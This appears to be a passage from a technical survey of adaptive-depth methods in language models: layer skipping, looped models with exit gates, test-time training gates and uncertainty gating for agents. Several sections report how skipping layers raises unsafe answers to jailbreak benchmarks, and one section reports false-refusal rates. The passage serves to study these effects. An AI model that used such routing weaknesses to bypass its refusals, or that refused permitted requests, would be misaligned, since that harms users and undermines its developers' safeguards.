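| Layers restored | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Unsafe, HarmBench | False refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| For the prompt | 9.6 | 5.0 | 27.6 |
| For the answer | 36.4 | 13.2 | 4.8 |
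| For both | 7.6 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

Restoring layers for the prompt removed most of the unsafe answers, while restoring them for the answer had little effect. The first WildJailbreak figure is consistent with a sample of 96 prompts and the other three with 250, so the row without restoration may come from a different sample. The comparison between restoring layers for the prompt and for the answer doesn't use that row.

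The experiment shows that the harm comes from the path a token takes when it skips a layer, but it can't separate the effect of the missing layer from that of the adapter, because forcing a layer to run also takes its adapter out of use. Once every layer runs, FlexiDepth is almost the original Llama again, apart from the scaling by g, so we would expect a rate near the original 8.3% under either explanation.

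Other results suggest that skipping or removing layers can do harm even without adapters. ShortGPT, which has no adapters, gave unsafe answers to 73% of StrongREJECT's requests. It also solved only 2% of GSM8K problems, so its failure to refuse may be part of a general collapse. Removing SafeDepth's adapters raised its rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 30% to 39%, but its GSM8K score also fell to 4%.

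Li and Harris tested Router-Tuning, a method that trains only the routers, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The version that skips whole layers raised unsafe answers on HarmBench from 4% to 81%. Unlike ShortGPT, it remained good at mathematics, and its GSM8K score rose slightly, from 70.7% to 72.0%. But its GSM8K answers were 6.4% longer than the original model's and used 7.0% more computation, so it apparently saved nothing per token. Either the router skipped very few layers or the computation count missed the savings, so it is hard to know how much of the harm came from skipping.

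Together, these results make it likely that skipping contributes to the unsafe answers, but they don't show how much of FlexiDepth's rise from 8% to 42% is due to skipping.

### More computation is not always safer

Li and Harris also restored FlexiDepth's layers one at a time. Running layer 18 or layer 20 for the whole prompt cut unsafe answers from 50.0% to 21.9%. Running layer 23 cut them only to 46.9%, layer 32 made no difference, and some layers increased them. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 32 prompts, in which layer 23 would have reduced the number of unsafe answers by only one. Layers 18 and 20 would have reduced it more, from 16 to 7, but the best result among 48 combinations of layer and phase will tend to overstate the true effect.

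More computation can also make the model too cautious. When Li and Harris restored all the layers for the prompt but not for the answer, false refusals on XSTest more than doubled. Restoring the answer's layers as well brought false refusals below FlexiDepth's usual rate.

One possible explanation is that the model detects harmful requests early but needs later layers to act on that information. Li and Harris trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the hidden state, to detect harmful requests at each layer. At layer 16, the probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 95% of the time. FlexiDepth never skips the first 16 layers, so this information is intact when a token reaches the first router. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probe at layer 20 flagged the prompt but the model still gave a harmful answer.

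A single routing decision can determine whether the model refuses a harmful request. When asked for a fake news report about a government disaster, the model refused when layer 21 processed the prompt and wrote the report when that layer was skipped. But skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in only six of 176 combinations of prompt and layer. FlexiDepth's unsafe answers probably come from many skips acting together, or from prompts on which the model was already close to complying.

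### How SafeDepth learns from finished answers

SafeDepth also keeps Llama frozen, but it can skip any of the 32 layers. Li and Harris first train each adapter to reproduce the output of the layer it replaces. They then train the router and adapters together on Tulu-v2, using the likelihood-based loss described earlier. The router receives the layer's number and whether the model is processing the prompt or writing, as well as the token's hidden state.

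After this first phase, SafeDepth gave unsafe answers to 46.8% of WildJailbreak requests, far more than the full model did. The KL term was meant to keep SafeDepth close to the full model, but training measured the divergence on Tulu-v2 texts, not on disguised harmful requests.

The second phase takes requests that receive an unsafe answer and searches for routing changes that would make the answer safe. Li and Harris take one layer at a time and reverse the router's decision for every prompt token, so that tokens that skipped the layer now run through it and vice versa. The model then generates a complete new answer. If that answer is safe, they restore the original routing and reverse the decision for one token at a time in that layer, generating a full answer after each change. The router recomputes all later decisions because the change alters the hidden states it receives.

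A change counts as successful only if the new answer is safe, complete and free of degenerate text. If no single change works, the search tries small combinations and keeps a successful combination as a group. Harmless requests serve as controls so that the router doesn't learn to refuse everything. GSM8K problems with known solutions provide supervision for correctness.

Searching by layer first requires far fewer answers. A 100-token prompt in a 32-layer model has 3,200 pairs of token and layer, and testing each pair would require generating 3,200 answers. If only one layer matters, the two-step search needs 132: one for each of the 32 layers, then one for each of the 100 tokens at that layer. But it can miss a useful change to one token if reversing the whole layer does harm at other tokens.

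The router then learns from a ranking loss. Let S be the router's score for the action that a change would introduce, averaged over the members if the change is a group. For each request, the loss is

−ln(sum of exp(S) over successful changes / sum of exp(S) over all tested changes).

Suppose the search tests three changes and only the first succeeds. If their scores are 0, 1 and 1, the fraction is 1/(1 + 2.72 + 2.72), or 0.16, and the loss is 1.86. Raising the first score to 2 increases the fraction to 0.58 and lowers the loss to 0.55. The higher score makes the router more likely to adopt the successful change but doesn't guarantee it, because the loss compares the tested changes with one another, while the router chooses between running and skipping at a single position.

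A second term in the loss preserves routing that already gives safe and useful answers. Li and Harris train only the router in this phase and repeat the search after each update. At inference, SafeDepth needs neither the search nor a safety judge.

This is direct supervision because a judgement on the finished answer becomes a label for particular decisions. Reinforcement learning on correctness, by contrast, usually rewards or penalises all the decisions behind an answer together. The labels are more specific, but getting them requires many answers to the same request.

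### What recovered and what did not

Li and Harris compared SafeDepth with a version that had only the first phase. All the figures are percentages.

| Measure | First phase only | Both phases |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | 46.8 | 30.2 |
| False refusals, XSTest | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| GSM8K | 67.8 | 66.6 |

The second phase reduced both unsafe answers and false refusals, so the router hadn't just learned to refuse more often. This phase increased computation by about 5%. As with the restored layers, the two WildJailbreak figures are consistent with different numbers of prompts, 250 and 96. The difference between the figures is about three standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance if the two samples are equally difficult.

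The improvement seems to extend beyond the requests used in training. The search used WildJailbreak and GSM8K, but SafeDepth also gave fewer unsafe answers than FlexiDepth on HarmBench-HJ (25.3% against 55.4%) and on a set of attacks from JailbreakBench (21.0% against 41.0%). Some of this advantage could come from SafeDepth's different design, since the test without the second phase didn't cover these benchmarks. WildGuard's rating is only a proxy for safety, so if the search relied on the same judge, Goodhart's law would apply to these scores too.

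SafeDepth is still much less safe than the original Llama, which gave unsafe answers to 8.3% of requests in WildJailbreak and 9.0% in HarmBench-HJ. SafeDepth used about a third more computation than Llama on WildJailbreak, where its answers were twice as long. On GSM8K, it used 30% less computation than Llama and scored 66.6%, compared with Llama's 70.4%.

Some qualities that the second phase didn't supervise failed to recover. SafeDepth scored 58.8% on MMLU, compared with 65.5% for FlexiDepth and 67.0% for the full model. On TruthfulQA it scored 47.1%, compared with 48.5% for FlexiDepth and 53.4% for the full model. But SafeDepth did better than FlexiDepth on code, which the second phase didn't supervise either, scoring 33.4% on HumanEval+ and 50.1% on MBPP+.

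The comparison with and without the second phase doesn't include MMLU or TruthfulQA, so it doesn't show which phase caused the losses. The first phase is a plausible cause of the drop on MMLU, because it let the router skip early layers. Luo and colleagues didn't let their router skip the first 16 layers, because earlier work showed that skipping them does more harm than skipping later ones, and Song and colleagues found that likelihood-scored MMLU was sensitive mainly to the earliest layers. But the second phase could also have contributed, since its controls were harmless WildJailbreak requests and maths problems rather than factual questions. Running both benchmarks on the first-phase model would show how much each phase contributed.

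## Exit gates in looped language models

SafeDepth trained its router while keeping the original Llama frozen. Looped language models are usually trained together with their exit gates, and the gate's probabilities also determine how strongly each loop is trained. If such a model performs badly, the gate may be stopping at the wrong time, or it may have damaged the model during training. Changing only the gate's target to a better one would correct only the stopping errors.

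### From halting units to an exit distribution

Ouro-1.4B, the smaller of two looped models that Zhu and colleagues trained, has 24 layers and runs them up to four times, feeding the output of each loop into the next. A token can therefore pass through 96 layers with the weights of only 24. The model can predict the next token after any loop, so it can easily stop early.

Learned stopping goes back to Graves's *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). As *Layer Flexible Adaptive Computational Time* (2018) explains, Graves's network produces a halting value between 0 and 1 after each round of computation and stops when the values add up to more than 1. The loss includes a "ponder cost", weighted by a time penalty. The ponder cost is the number of rounds plus the amount by which the total fell short of 1 before the last round.

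*Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) points out that the ponder cost can jump when a halting value changes slightly. Suppose the second, third and fourth halting values are all 1/3. If the first is slightly above 1/3, the network stops after three rounds at a cost of about 3.33. If it is slightly below, the network needs a fourth round and the cost is about 4. Gradient descent follows the slope of the cost, which doesn't reflect the jump.

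In *PonderNet* (2021), Banino, Balaguer and Blundell replaced the running total with a probability distribution, and Ouro's gate follows their design. Let e_t be the probability of stopping after loop t, given that the model has reached it. The probability of stopping exactly there is

p_t = e_t × (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − e_{t−1}),

and the last loop takes whatever probability remains. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three of four loops, the exit distribution is 0.10, 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. In use, Ouro adds up these probabilities and stops once the total reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would stop this token after loop 2, and a threshold of 0.9 would make it run all four loops.

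The training loss weights the prediction from each loop by its exit probability:

loss = p₁ NLL₁ + p₂ NLL₂ + … + p_T NLL_T + β × KL(p‖prior).

PonderNet's prior is a geometric distribution, which favours early exits and sets the expected number of steps. The KL term also keeps some probability on every step so that the model continues to explore all steps.

The exit distribution therefore determines both when the model stops and how much each loop matters in training. In the example above, lowering the NLL by 0.1 nats at loop 2 lowers the loss by 0.045, while the same improvement at loop 4 lowers it by only 0.018. Training then improves loop 2 most, because the gate already tends to stop there.

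### How Ouro's gate learns

Zhu and colleagues trained the gate and the model together on 7.7 trillion tokens. They found that without a regulariser, the gate tends to settle on the last loop. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate assigns them more probability. Those loops then receive more training and improve further, so the gate shifts still more probability to them.

To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues used a uniform prior, which is equivalent to rewarding the entropy of the exit distribution. This first stage doesn't penalize computation. If the NLLs were fixed and available to the gate, the best exit probabilities would be proportional to exp(−NLL_t/β). β was 0.05 for most of the training, so a loop with an NLL 0.05 nats lower than another's would get 2.7 times the probability.

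In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the model and trained only the gate. After each loop from the second onward, the gate's target probability of continuing is

w = σ(50 × (I − 0.005)),

where I is the amount by which that loop lowered the NLL of the true next token, or zero if the NLL rose. A token that has just improved is a good candidate for another loop, although the next one may not help.

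The target is almost the same for a gain of 0.1 nats (0.99) as for a gain of 3 nats (1.00). For no gain it is 0.44, so it never strongly favours stopping. Suppose the gate can't distinguish date tokens, which gain 1.3 nats from a loop, from neighbours that gain nothing. The average gain exceeds 0.005 nats if more than one token in 260 belongs to a date, but the average target exceeds 0.5 only if more than about one in nine does. Loss improvement is a more direct target than the first stage's, but it can still give too little weight to rare tokens on which an answer depends.

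The second stage of training improved the gate on MMLU. At an average of 2.5 loops, the 1.4B model scored about 64% with the first-stage gate and 66% after the second stage, compared with 67% when it always ran four loops. An untrained rule that exited once the hidden state had almost stopped changing came within one or two points of the trained gate. Zhu and colleagues scored MMLU by the likelihood of the answer options, so this test is close to the gate's training signal.

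### What the later loops contribute

Zhu and colleagues also forced the models to stop after a fixed number of loops. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the 1.4B base model on MMLU and of a reasoning-tuned version on two sets of competition problems. Most of the training used four loops, fewer than the eight used for some of these results.

| Test | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
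|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 64.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 2.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 66.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 38.0 |

Stopping after two loops kept 90% of the MMLU score but only 54% of the score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The two versions had different training, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits the pattern in layer-skipping models, where written reasoning suffered most. However, the larger reasoning model solved fewer AIME 2024 problems with four loops (64.7%) than with three (70.3%).

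The benefit also varied by subject. Between one loop and four, accuracy on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions rose from 31% to 79%, while accuracy on global facts rose only from 36% to 39%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that looping helps a model combine knowledge rather than store more of it. In a separate experiment, small models memorised about two bits per parameter with or without loops. But accuracy also rose from 42% to 84% in high-school psychology and from 44% to 82% in geography, which both depend heavily on recall. Early exits could therefore reduce factual accuracy as well as weaken reasoning.

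Zhu and colleagues also tested safety by giving the models 330 requests for prohibited content and having GPT-4o rate how harmful the answers were. Harmfulness fell as the number of loops rose from one to eight, even though accuracy on most standard tests peaked around four. With four loops, 0.9% of the 1.4B reasoning model's answers and 0.3% of the 2.6B reasoning model's answers received the worst rating. These tests used fixed loop counts, so they don't show how often the gate, which isn't directly trained to wait until the model has recognised a harmful request, would stop before that point.

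Zhu and colleagues call a reasoning process faithful if its steps are correct and determine the answer. They asked Ouro whether pairs of questions from the website Quora meant the same thing, and read out an answer after each loop. Answers after loops 2 and 3 agreed on 55.1% of 1,000 pairs, and answers after loops 2 and 4 agreed on 36.1%. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that later loops revise the answer instead of justifying one the model has already chosen.

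The figures show that later loops affect the answer, since stopping at loop 2 would have changed it for nearly two-thirds of the pairs. Random answers to a yes-or-no question would agree about half the time, so 36.1% agreement suggests that the two loops tended to give opposite answers. The figures don't show that the revisions are sound, because they don't measure which answer was right.

### When joint training damages the model

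Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, separate the trajectory (the sequence of hidden states the loops produce) from the readout (the rule for choosing where to stop). They trained small four-layer models with up to six loops on arithmetic modulo 23. Each problem had up to ten operations and a one-token answer.

Popescu and colleagues trained some models with a PonderNet-style gate. Others had no gate, and their loss gave each loop a fixed weight. The best version used weights of 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17, so early loops received much of the training. After training, the researchers added a confidence rule that stopped the model when the gap between its two highest scores passed a threshold. They chose the threshold on separate problems, without the statistical guarantees that some methods provide.

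The table shows the number of loops each method needed to reach 95% accuracy, averaged over three training runs. For the gated models, "uniform" and "early-weighted" describe the prior.

| Method | Uniform | Early-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, confidence rule | 2.19 | 1.38 |
| Linear gate | 4.49 | 2.80 |
| Two-layer gate | 4.30 | 3.58 |

Popescu and colleagues gave the gates an advantage by reporting the best regularisation strength for each. With early weighting, the fixed-weight models reached 99% accuracy in about 1.5 loops, while the gated models never reached 98%. But putting even more weight on the first loop lowered the accuracy of the later ones.

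One gated model lost little accuracy by stopping early. It got 75.4% of problems right when its gate stopped it after an average of 1.59 loops, and 76.1% when it ran all six. A fixed-weight model got 100% both with six loops and with an average of 1.26. Most of the gated model's deficit came from having learned the task badly. Within six loops, a different stopping rule could have raised its accuracy much only if earlier loops had solved problems that the last one missed.

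Popescu and colleagues then froze the trained models and fitted new gates to them. On the fixed-weight model, the new gates stopped early with accuracy close to the final loop's. On models trained jointly with a gate, the new gates did no better than the old ones. A two-layer gate didn't solve the problem either, so the limit was the trajectory rather than the gate's capacity. PonderNet's target worked better than one based on Ouro's loss improvement, which tended to make gates stop later without gaining accuracy. This differs from the MMLU result for Ouro, perhaps because the models and tasks are so different.

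Joint training can cause this damage in small looped language models. Zhu and colleagues found that, as these models saw more text, the NLL of their early loops sometimes rose while the total loss fell. They suggest that when a model's capacity is limited, training improves the later loops and lets the early ones get worse, because the gate puts most of the weight on the later ones. In one set of measurements, the average exit probabilities over four loops were 0.0004, 0.0855, 0.3793 and 0.5348. With those weights, a one-nat rise in the NLL at loop 1 would add only 0.0004 to the loss.

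*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) also found PonderNet-style training unstable. On binary addition, the results depended on the order of the training data, and the gate often ended up stopping at nearly the same loop every time. A gate trained by reinforcement learning was more accurate on problems unlike the training data and varied less between runs.

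The difference isn't always so large. When the task was to decide whether a bit string has an odd number of ones, linear gates matched the fixed-weight models at 99.6% accuracy under the uniform prior but needed 1.77 loops instead of 1.30. On the released Ouro models, Popescu and colleagues compared the trained gate with the best of several simple rules on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons, by at most 0.3 points. It used fewer loops in seven and was better on both measures in three. Choosing the best rule for each benchmark also favours the rules, even though the choice was made on separate data. Ouro's gate is therefore competitive. We can't tell from this comparison whether joint training harmed the model, because both methods use the same trajectory.

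### Telling damage from a bad target

Proxy-signal misalignment probably does not explain the arithmetic results. The answer is a single token, so filler words cannot obscure its NLL and earlier mistakes in the answer cannot compound. Gates with the same likelihood-based target also worked well once fitted to a good trajectory. Replacing the target with correct answers would not have given the model abilities it had failed to learn.

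Running all the computation is a simple way to tell the two faults apart. If accuracy returns, the model is intact and the gate's decisions caused the loss. FlexiDepth's refusals mostly returned when Li and Harris restored the skipped layers. If accuracy stays low, training has made the model itself worse, as in the gated arithmetic model. GateSkip similarly lost seven points on written answers before any token skipped a layer, although its fine-tuning data may have contributed.

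When the full model is intact, the gate could still have failed because it couldn't recognise hard tokens. To test the likelihood target, an engineer could freeze the model and train two gates of the same design, one to predict loss improvement and the other to predict correct answers. If the second gate gave more correct answers with the same number of loops, the likelihood target would be at fault. Popescu and colleagues didn't make this comparison, but for some Ouro benchmarks they calculated the accuracy of stopping at the first loop with a correct answer. This accuracy was higher than any practical rule achieved. Part of the gap is luck, because a model that changes its guess from loop to loop gets several chances at each question.

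Likelihood can nevertheless fail to reflect the value of extra loops in a model without an exit gate. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model and varied how many loops it used to read the prompt, while always using five to write the answer. All figures except perplexity are percentages.

| Loops for the prompt | Perplexity | GSM8K | MBPP+ |
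|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.07 | 47.9 | 27.3 |
| 3 | 3.08 | 44.3 | 26.4 |
| 2 | 3.11 | 33.1 | 20.3 |
| 1 | 3.31 | 6.2 | 0.9 |

Cutting the loops from five to two raised perplexity by only 1.3% but lost almost a third of the correct answers on GSM8K. Joint training with a gate can't explain this, because all four rows use the same model. However, the way Huang and colleagues measured perplexity may exaggerate the contrast. The model processed the first half of a long text with fewer loops, and they scored only the second half, where most tokens also had plenty of nearby text that the model had processed in full. On GSM8K, by contrast, the model processed the entire question with fewer loops.

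### Four versions of the same reward

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the form of a likelihood reward matters. Their controller learns a distribution of loop counts for training, rather than deciding when to stop on a particular input. It draws a count for each small batch and raises the probability of counts that yield a high reward. The researchers compared four rewards, each calculated from the batch's average cross-entropy (CE): −CE, −log CE, −exp(CE) and exp(−CE), the inverse of perplexity.

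All four rewards rise when cross-entropy falls, so they rank any two batches the same way, but they differ in how much weight they give each improvement. Lowering the cross-entropy from 3 to 2 nats raises inverse perplexity by 0.086, nearly three times as much as lowering it from 4 to 3. With −exp(CE), the drop from 4 to 3 counts nearly three times as much as the drop from 3 to 2. Huang and colleagues rescaled the rewards to a similar spread, so their comparison mainly tested this difference in weighting.

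The choice of reward barely changed the results. In models with 100 million parameters, validation perplexity ranged from 6.79 to 6.85, and average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests ranged from 39.8% to 40.3%. Inverse perplexity had the highest accuracy, followed by plain cross-entropy. At 400 million parameters, where Huang and colleagues tested only those two, cross-entropy was ahead by 48.3% to 47.8%. With one training run for each reward, differences this small could easily be due to chance. None of the four rewards contains any information about correctness that cross-entropy lacks.

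The spread of loop counts in training mattered more. At 1.6 billion parameters, removing the entropy term from the controller's objective lowered GSM8K accuracy from 47.9% to 36.5%, while perplexity rose only from 3.07 to 3.12. In that test, to save memory, the model kept only the keys and values from each earlier token's last loop. When it kept them from every loop, removing the entropy term improved perplexity from 3.54 to 3.53 but still lowered GSM8K accuracy from 50.3% to 47.2%.

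The distribution didn't have to be learned during training either. Huang and colleagues trained a new 100-million-parameter model and kept the controller's final distribution from the original run fixed throughout. Perplexity was 5.63, compared with 5.67 for the original run, but average accuracy on seven tests was a point lower.

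## Gating by surprise or uncertainty when the data change

A gate that runs extra computation whenever a measure of surprise or uncertainty is high needs no training of its own. It works only if the measure predicts where the computation helps, and that relationship can fail when the data distribution shifts. In PonderTTT, a gate for test-time training, the relationship held when the text changed from Python to other programming languages. In a study of agents (language models that act step by step in an environment), it reversed between tasks, and even between models on the same task.

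### Updating weights on surprising text

Sim (2025), in *When to Ponder*, added a test-time-training layer to GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and froze their original weights. The layer has a small set of "fast" weights, W, which it can change as it reads. It turns the hidden states into keys K and values V, then tries to predict V − K from K. Its reconstruction error is

‖LayerNorm(KW + b) − (V − K)‖²,

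where b is a bias and LayerNorm puts the numbers on a standard scale. A gradient step on this error adjusts W to the text.

The gate decides once per chunk of 512 tokens. If the error on a chunk exceeds a threshold τ, the model takes one gradient step and processes the chunk again with the new weights. Otherwise it keeps its first predictions. Sim reasons that a high error means the fast weights fit the text badly, so an update is more likely to help. Computing the error doesn't require the true next token, so the gate can also work when the model is deployed.

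Sim wanted the model to update on half the chunks, so the threshold adjusts to keep the update rate close to that. For example, if 60% of recent decisions were updates, the threshold rises by 1%.

*Learning to Ponder* (Sim, 2025) describes an earlier version with a learned gate. Its loss was mainly next-token NLL plus 0.1 times the amount by which the update rate exceeded a target. The gate settled at an update rate of about 76% in training whether the target was 50% or 20%, and reached 83% on test data. Exceeding a 50% target by 26 points added only 0.026 nats to the loss. In the later experiments, updating on every chunk lowered the smallest model's NLL on Python by 0.6 nats, so the penalty was probably too weak to matter.

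### From reconstruction error to working code

PonderTTT uses reconstruction error as a proxy for how much an update will lower NLL, and lower NLL as a proxy for working code.

Sim measured how much an update lowered each chunk's NLL and compared this gain with the chunk's reconstruction error. On Python, the correlation between error and gain was 0.84 for the smallest model and 0.43, 0.62 and 0.61 for the larger ones. Although the layers had learned only from Python, the correlations for the two largest models on JavaScript, Java and Go were between 0.58 and 0.84, and five of these six were higher than the same model's on Python. Sim suggests that easy and hard chunks differ more in an unfamiliar language, which would make them easier to tell apart.

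It is less clear why the error predicts the gain. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) reports training models from scratch with every update reversed, so that each one raised the reconstruction error instead of lowering it. These models did about as well on their tasks as ordinary ones, so updates may help for some reason other than better reconstruction. Sim's measured correlations are still valid, but without knowing the mechanism it is hard to predict which other shifts they would hold under.

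A similar rule can fail when information merely changes position within a text. Swamynathan (2026), in *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval*, used reconstruction error to choose which tokens a model should store exactly, and tested this by hiding a string of digits in a long story. The gate stored at most 1% of the digits when they came a tenth of the way through, but 49% to 66% when they came halfway through the longer texts. Early in a text, the fast weights have not yet adapted to it, so every token has a high error and the digits don't stand out. The model never retrieved the full string, even when Swamynathan forced it to store the digits. The model had only 15.8 million parameters, and the paper retracts the gains reported in its first version.

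Sim measured only teacher-forced NLL for PonderTTT and ran no code, so the study can't show whether lower NLL led to better programs. Teacher forcing also lets the gate examine a whole chunk before the model predicts it again. Sim notes that when a model writes its own text, an update could affect only the tokens that follow, so the gains may be smaller in practice.

Two results suggest that the NLL gains might not carry over in full. Wang's Skip-Gate lost more than two points on code tests while perplexity barely changed. *Syntax Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that small models trained to repair code reached an NLL of 0.076 nats per token without producing any exact matches with the correct repair. Copying the faulty program often lowers NLL, because most of a repaired program is the same as the original. Exact match is a strict test, however, since a different repair might also work.

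### The gain over random updating

Sim's headline result is that the gate achieves 82% to 89% of an oracle's gain on Python. The oracle knows how much an update would lower the NLL of each chunk, and updates on the half with the largest gains. The measure is

recovery = (NLL without updates − NLL with the gate) / (NLL without updates − NLL with the oracle).

A gate that picks half the chunks at random already scores well on recovery, where never updating scores zero. Sim also reports the NLL for random updating, which is enough to calculate its recovery. The last column below gives the share of the gap between random updating and the oracle that the gate closed. All figures are percentages.

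| Language and model | Random updating | PonderTTT | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, smallest | 79 | 89 | 49 |
| Python, largest | 70 | 84 | 46 |
| JavaScript, smallest | 60 | 83 | 57 |
| Java, largest | 56 | 80 | 55 |
| Go, smallest | 79 | 84 | 25 |
| Go, largest | 80 | 84 | 18 |

Most of the headline figure therefore comes from updating at all. Where Sim reports random updating for comparison, the gate's choice of chunks adds 7 to 14 points on Python, 17 to 29 on JavaScript and Java, and only about 4 or 5 on Go.

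The results on Go show a weakness of the fixed update rate. The smallest model had an NLL of 6.13 without updates (a perplexity of about 459), 4.01 with the gate (about 55) and 2.37 when it updated on every chunk (about 11). With half the updates, the oracle reached 3.62. Most chunks of Go must have benefited considerably, so the number of updates mattered more than the choice of chunks. But the moving threshold keeps the update rate near 50% however unfamiliar the text is.

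The update rate also stays the same when updates help little. When Sim shuffled the tokens of Python files, updating on about half the chunks lowered NLL by only 0.8%, compared with 14.9% on normal files. Reconstruction error helps the gate select chunks within a fixed budget, but the gate cannot adjust the size of that budget.

The savings are also modest. Updating on half the chunks instead of all of them cuts the layer's computation by a third, but Sim found little difference in running time.

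The gate agreed with the oracle on only 57% to 60% of chunks, compared with about 52% for random updating, so it probably gets most of its advantage from a minority of chunks with very large gains. Sim also says that a variant based on how much an update reduces the reconstruction error captured 90.5% of the oracle's gain over random updating, but the NLLs reported for that test (1.995 for random, 1.988 for the variant and 1.950 for the oracle) give only 16%. All the results come from single runs.

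### When high uncertainty points the other way

Agents are a harder test because their tasks can change much more than the programming language does. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies gates that decide at each step whether an agent should act at once or first try out alternatives. To try out alternatives in four of the six environments, the agent simulates five candidate actions for three steps each, repeats this five times and chooses the action with the best average score. In the programming environment, the model writes three programs and submits the first that passes the tests. In the shopping environment, it simulates three complete plans.

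Many such gates use token entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many. The usual assumption is that more computation helps at high-entropy steps. Li and colleagues tested this on three small models by measuring the rank correlation between entropy and the benefit of the simulations.

| Environment | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
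|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | −0.33 | +0.18 | −0.35 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | −0.12 | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| APPS (programming) | +0.32 | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | +0.13 | +0.34 | +0.29 |
| TWExpress (text games) | −0.29 | – | – |
| Plancraft (planning in a Minecraft-like world) | −0.02 | – | −0.18 |

The dashes mark combinations with too little usable data. Only WebShop has a positive correlation for every model. On FEVER, running simulations when entropy is high would put them at the right steps for Llama and the wrong ones for Phi.

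Li and colleagues explain the reversal by distinguishing two kinds of state. In a decision-difficult state, the agent is uncertain because it has several good options. For example, a programmer who knows three plausible algorithms can test them all to find out which works. In an intervention-unsuitable state, the agent is uncertain because something is missing or misleading. A fact-checker who hasn't found the relevant document can't make up for it by comparing five guesses.

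Their simple model assumes that the benefit of computation rises by β per unit of entropy in decision-difficult states and falls by α in unsuitable ones. If a share p of states is unsuitable, the average slope is

β − (α + β)p,

which is zero when p = β/(α + β). Suppose an extra nat of entropy raises the benefit by 0.2 in decision-difficult states and lowers it by 0.3 in unsuitable ones. The slope then changes sign when 40% of states are unsuitable. In an environment where 20% are, it is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.10. Where 70% are, it is −0.15, and a gate that computes when entropy is high picks the worst states. Recalibrating the entropy threshold can't solve this, because two states with the same entropy can need opposite decisions.

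The model can also explain why the correlation differs between language models. On the same question, one language model may be choosing between good options while another lacks the knowledge to answer. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for written reasoning, which helped some models and hurt others on the same benchmark.

The direct evidence for the two kinds of state is mixed. As predicted, the correlation on HotpotQA fell from −0.18 early in a task to −0.44 later, when the agent had already failed to find what it needed. When Li and colleagues supplied the right documents on the same benchmark, the correlation rose from −0.04 to +0.31, also as predicted. But when they restricted the documents, it rose to +0.12, although it should have become more negative. The starting value of −0.04 also differs greatly from the −0.33 they report elsewhere for the same model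 and environment.

### Wasted computation and harmful computation

Simulations can be useful in both low-entropy and high-entropy states even when their benefit is negatively correlated with entropy. Suppose they improve the action in 60% of low-entropy states and 30% of high-entropy ones. A gate that chooses the high-entropy states uses its budget where simulations help less often, but the agent does no worse than it would with no simulations.

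In classical theory, computation can't make a decision worse on average, apart from the resources it uses, because the agent can ignore the result. Li and colleagues point out that their agents can't ignore it, since the simulations determine the action. A three-step simulation may lead an agent to choose an action that looks good at first but fails later. The success rates they report for Qwen3-4B, in per cent, show where this mattered. DIAL is their own gate, and the last column shows it with the sign of every learned weight reversed.

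| Environment | No simulations | Always simulate | DIAL | DIAL reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 49.0 | 97.0 | 95.2 | 58.2 |
| WebShop | 7.2 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 20.6 |
| FEVER | 37.0 | 59.8 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| TWExpress | 67.5 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 96.2 |
| APPS | 60.5 | 79.5 | 73.0 | 70.5 |
| Plancraft | 29.8 | 22.8 | 23.3 | 20.5 |

Always simulating helped in five of the six environments. The reversed gate did worse than never simulating only on FEVER and Plancraft, although Li and colleagues say that a gate with the wrong direction is worse than no extra computation. On HotpotQA and WebShop, the reversed gate lost most of the available gain but still beat an agent that never simulated. Li and colleagues don't report how often the reversed gates ran simulations, so some of the loss may come from running too few simulations rather than from choosing the wrong steps.

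These results also depend on unusually good feedback. The simulations compare actions using the environment's own score, which an agent answering a real user's question wouldn't have.

### Learning the direction from data

A gate can learn the wrong direction from its training data. Many systems run simulations only in high-entropy states, so their data don't show how well simulations would work elsewhere. In the example above, the data would show that simulations help 30% of the time in high-entropy states, but not that they help 60% of the time in low-entropy states. A gate trained on such data keeps the assumption that simulations are most useful when entropy is high.

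DIAL avoids this selection bias by flipping a coin at each step of 50 practice episodes to decide whether the agent runs simulations. When the agent runs them, it records whether they found a better action than the one it would have taken. A logistic regression then learns a positive or negative weight for each of several features, such as entropy, the number of steps so far and the number of available actions. A language model proposes five more features for each environment, and the regression discards those that don't help.

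Compared with six fixed-rule gates, DIAL had the highest success rate in 16 of 18 combinations of environment and model. Some leads were small, such as 95.5% against 95.0% on HotpotQA with Llama. On Qwen3-4B, DIAL used about a quarter fewer tokens than always simulating, averaged over the six environments.

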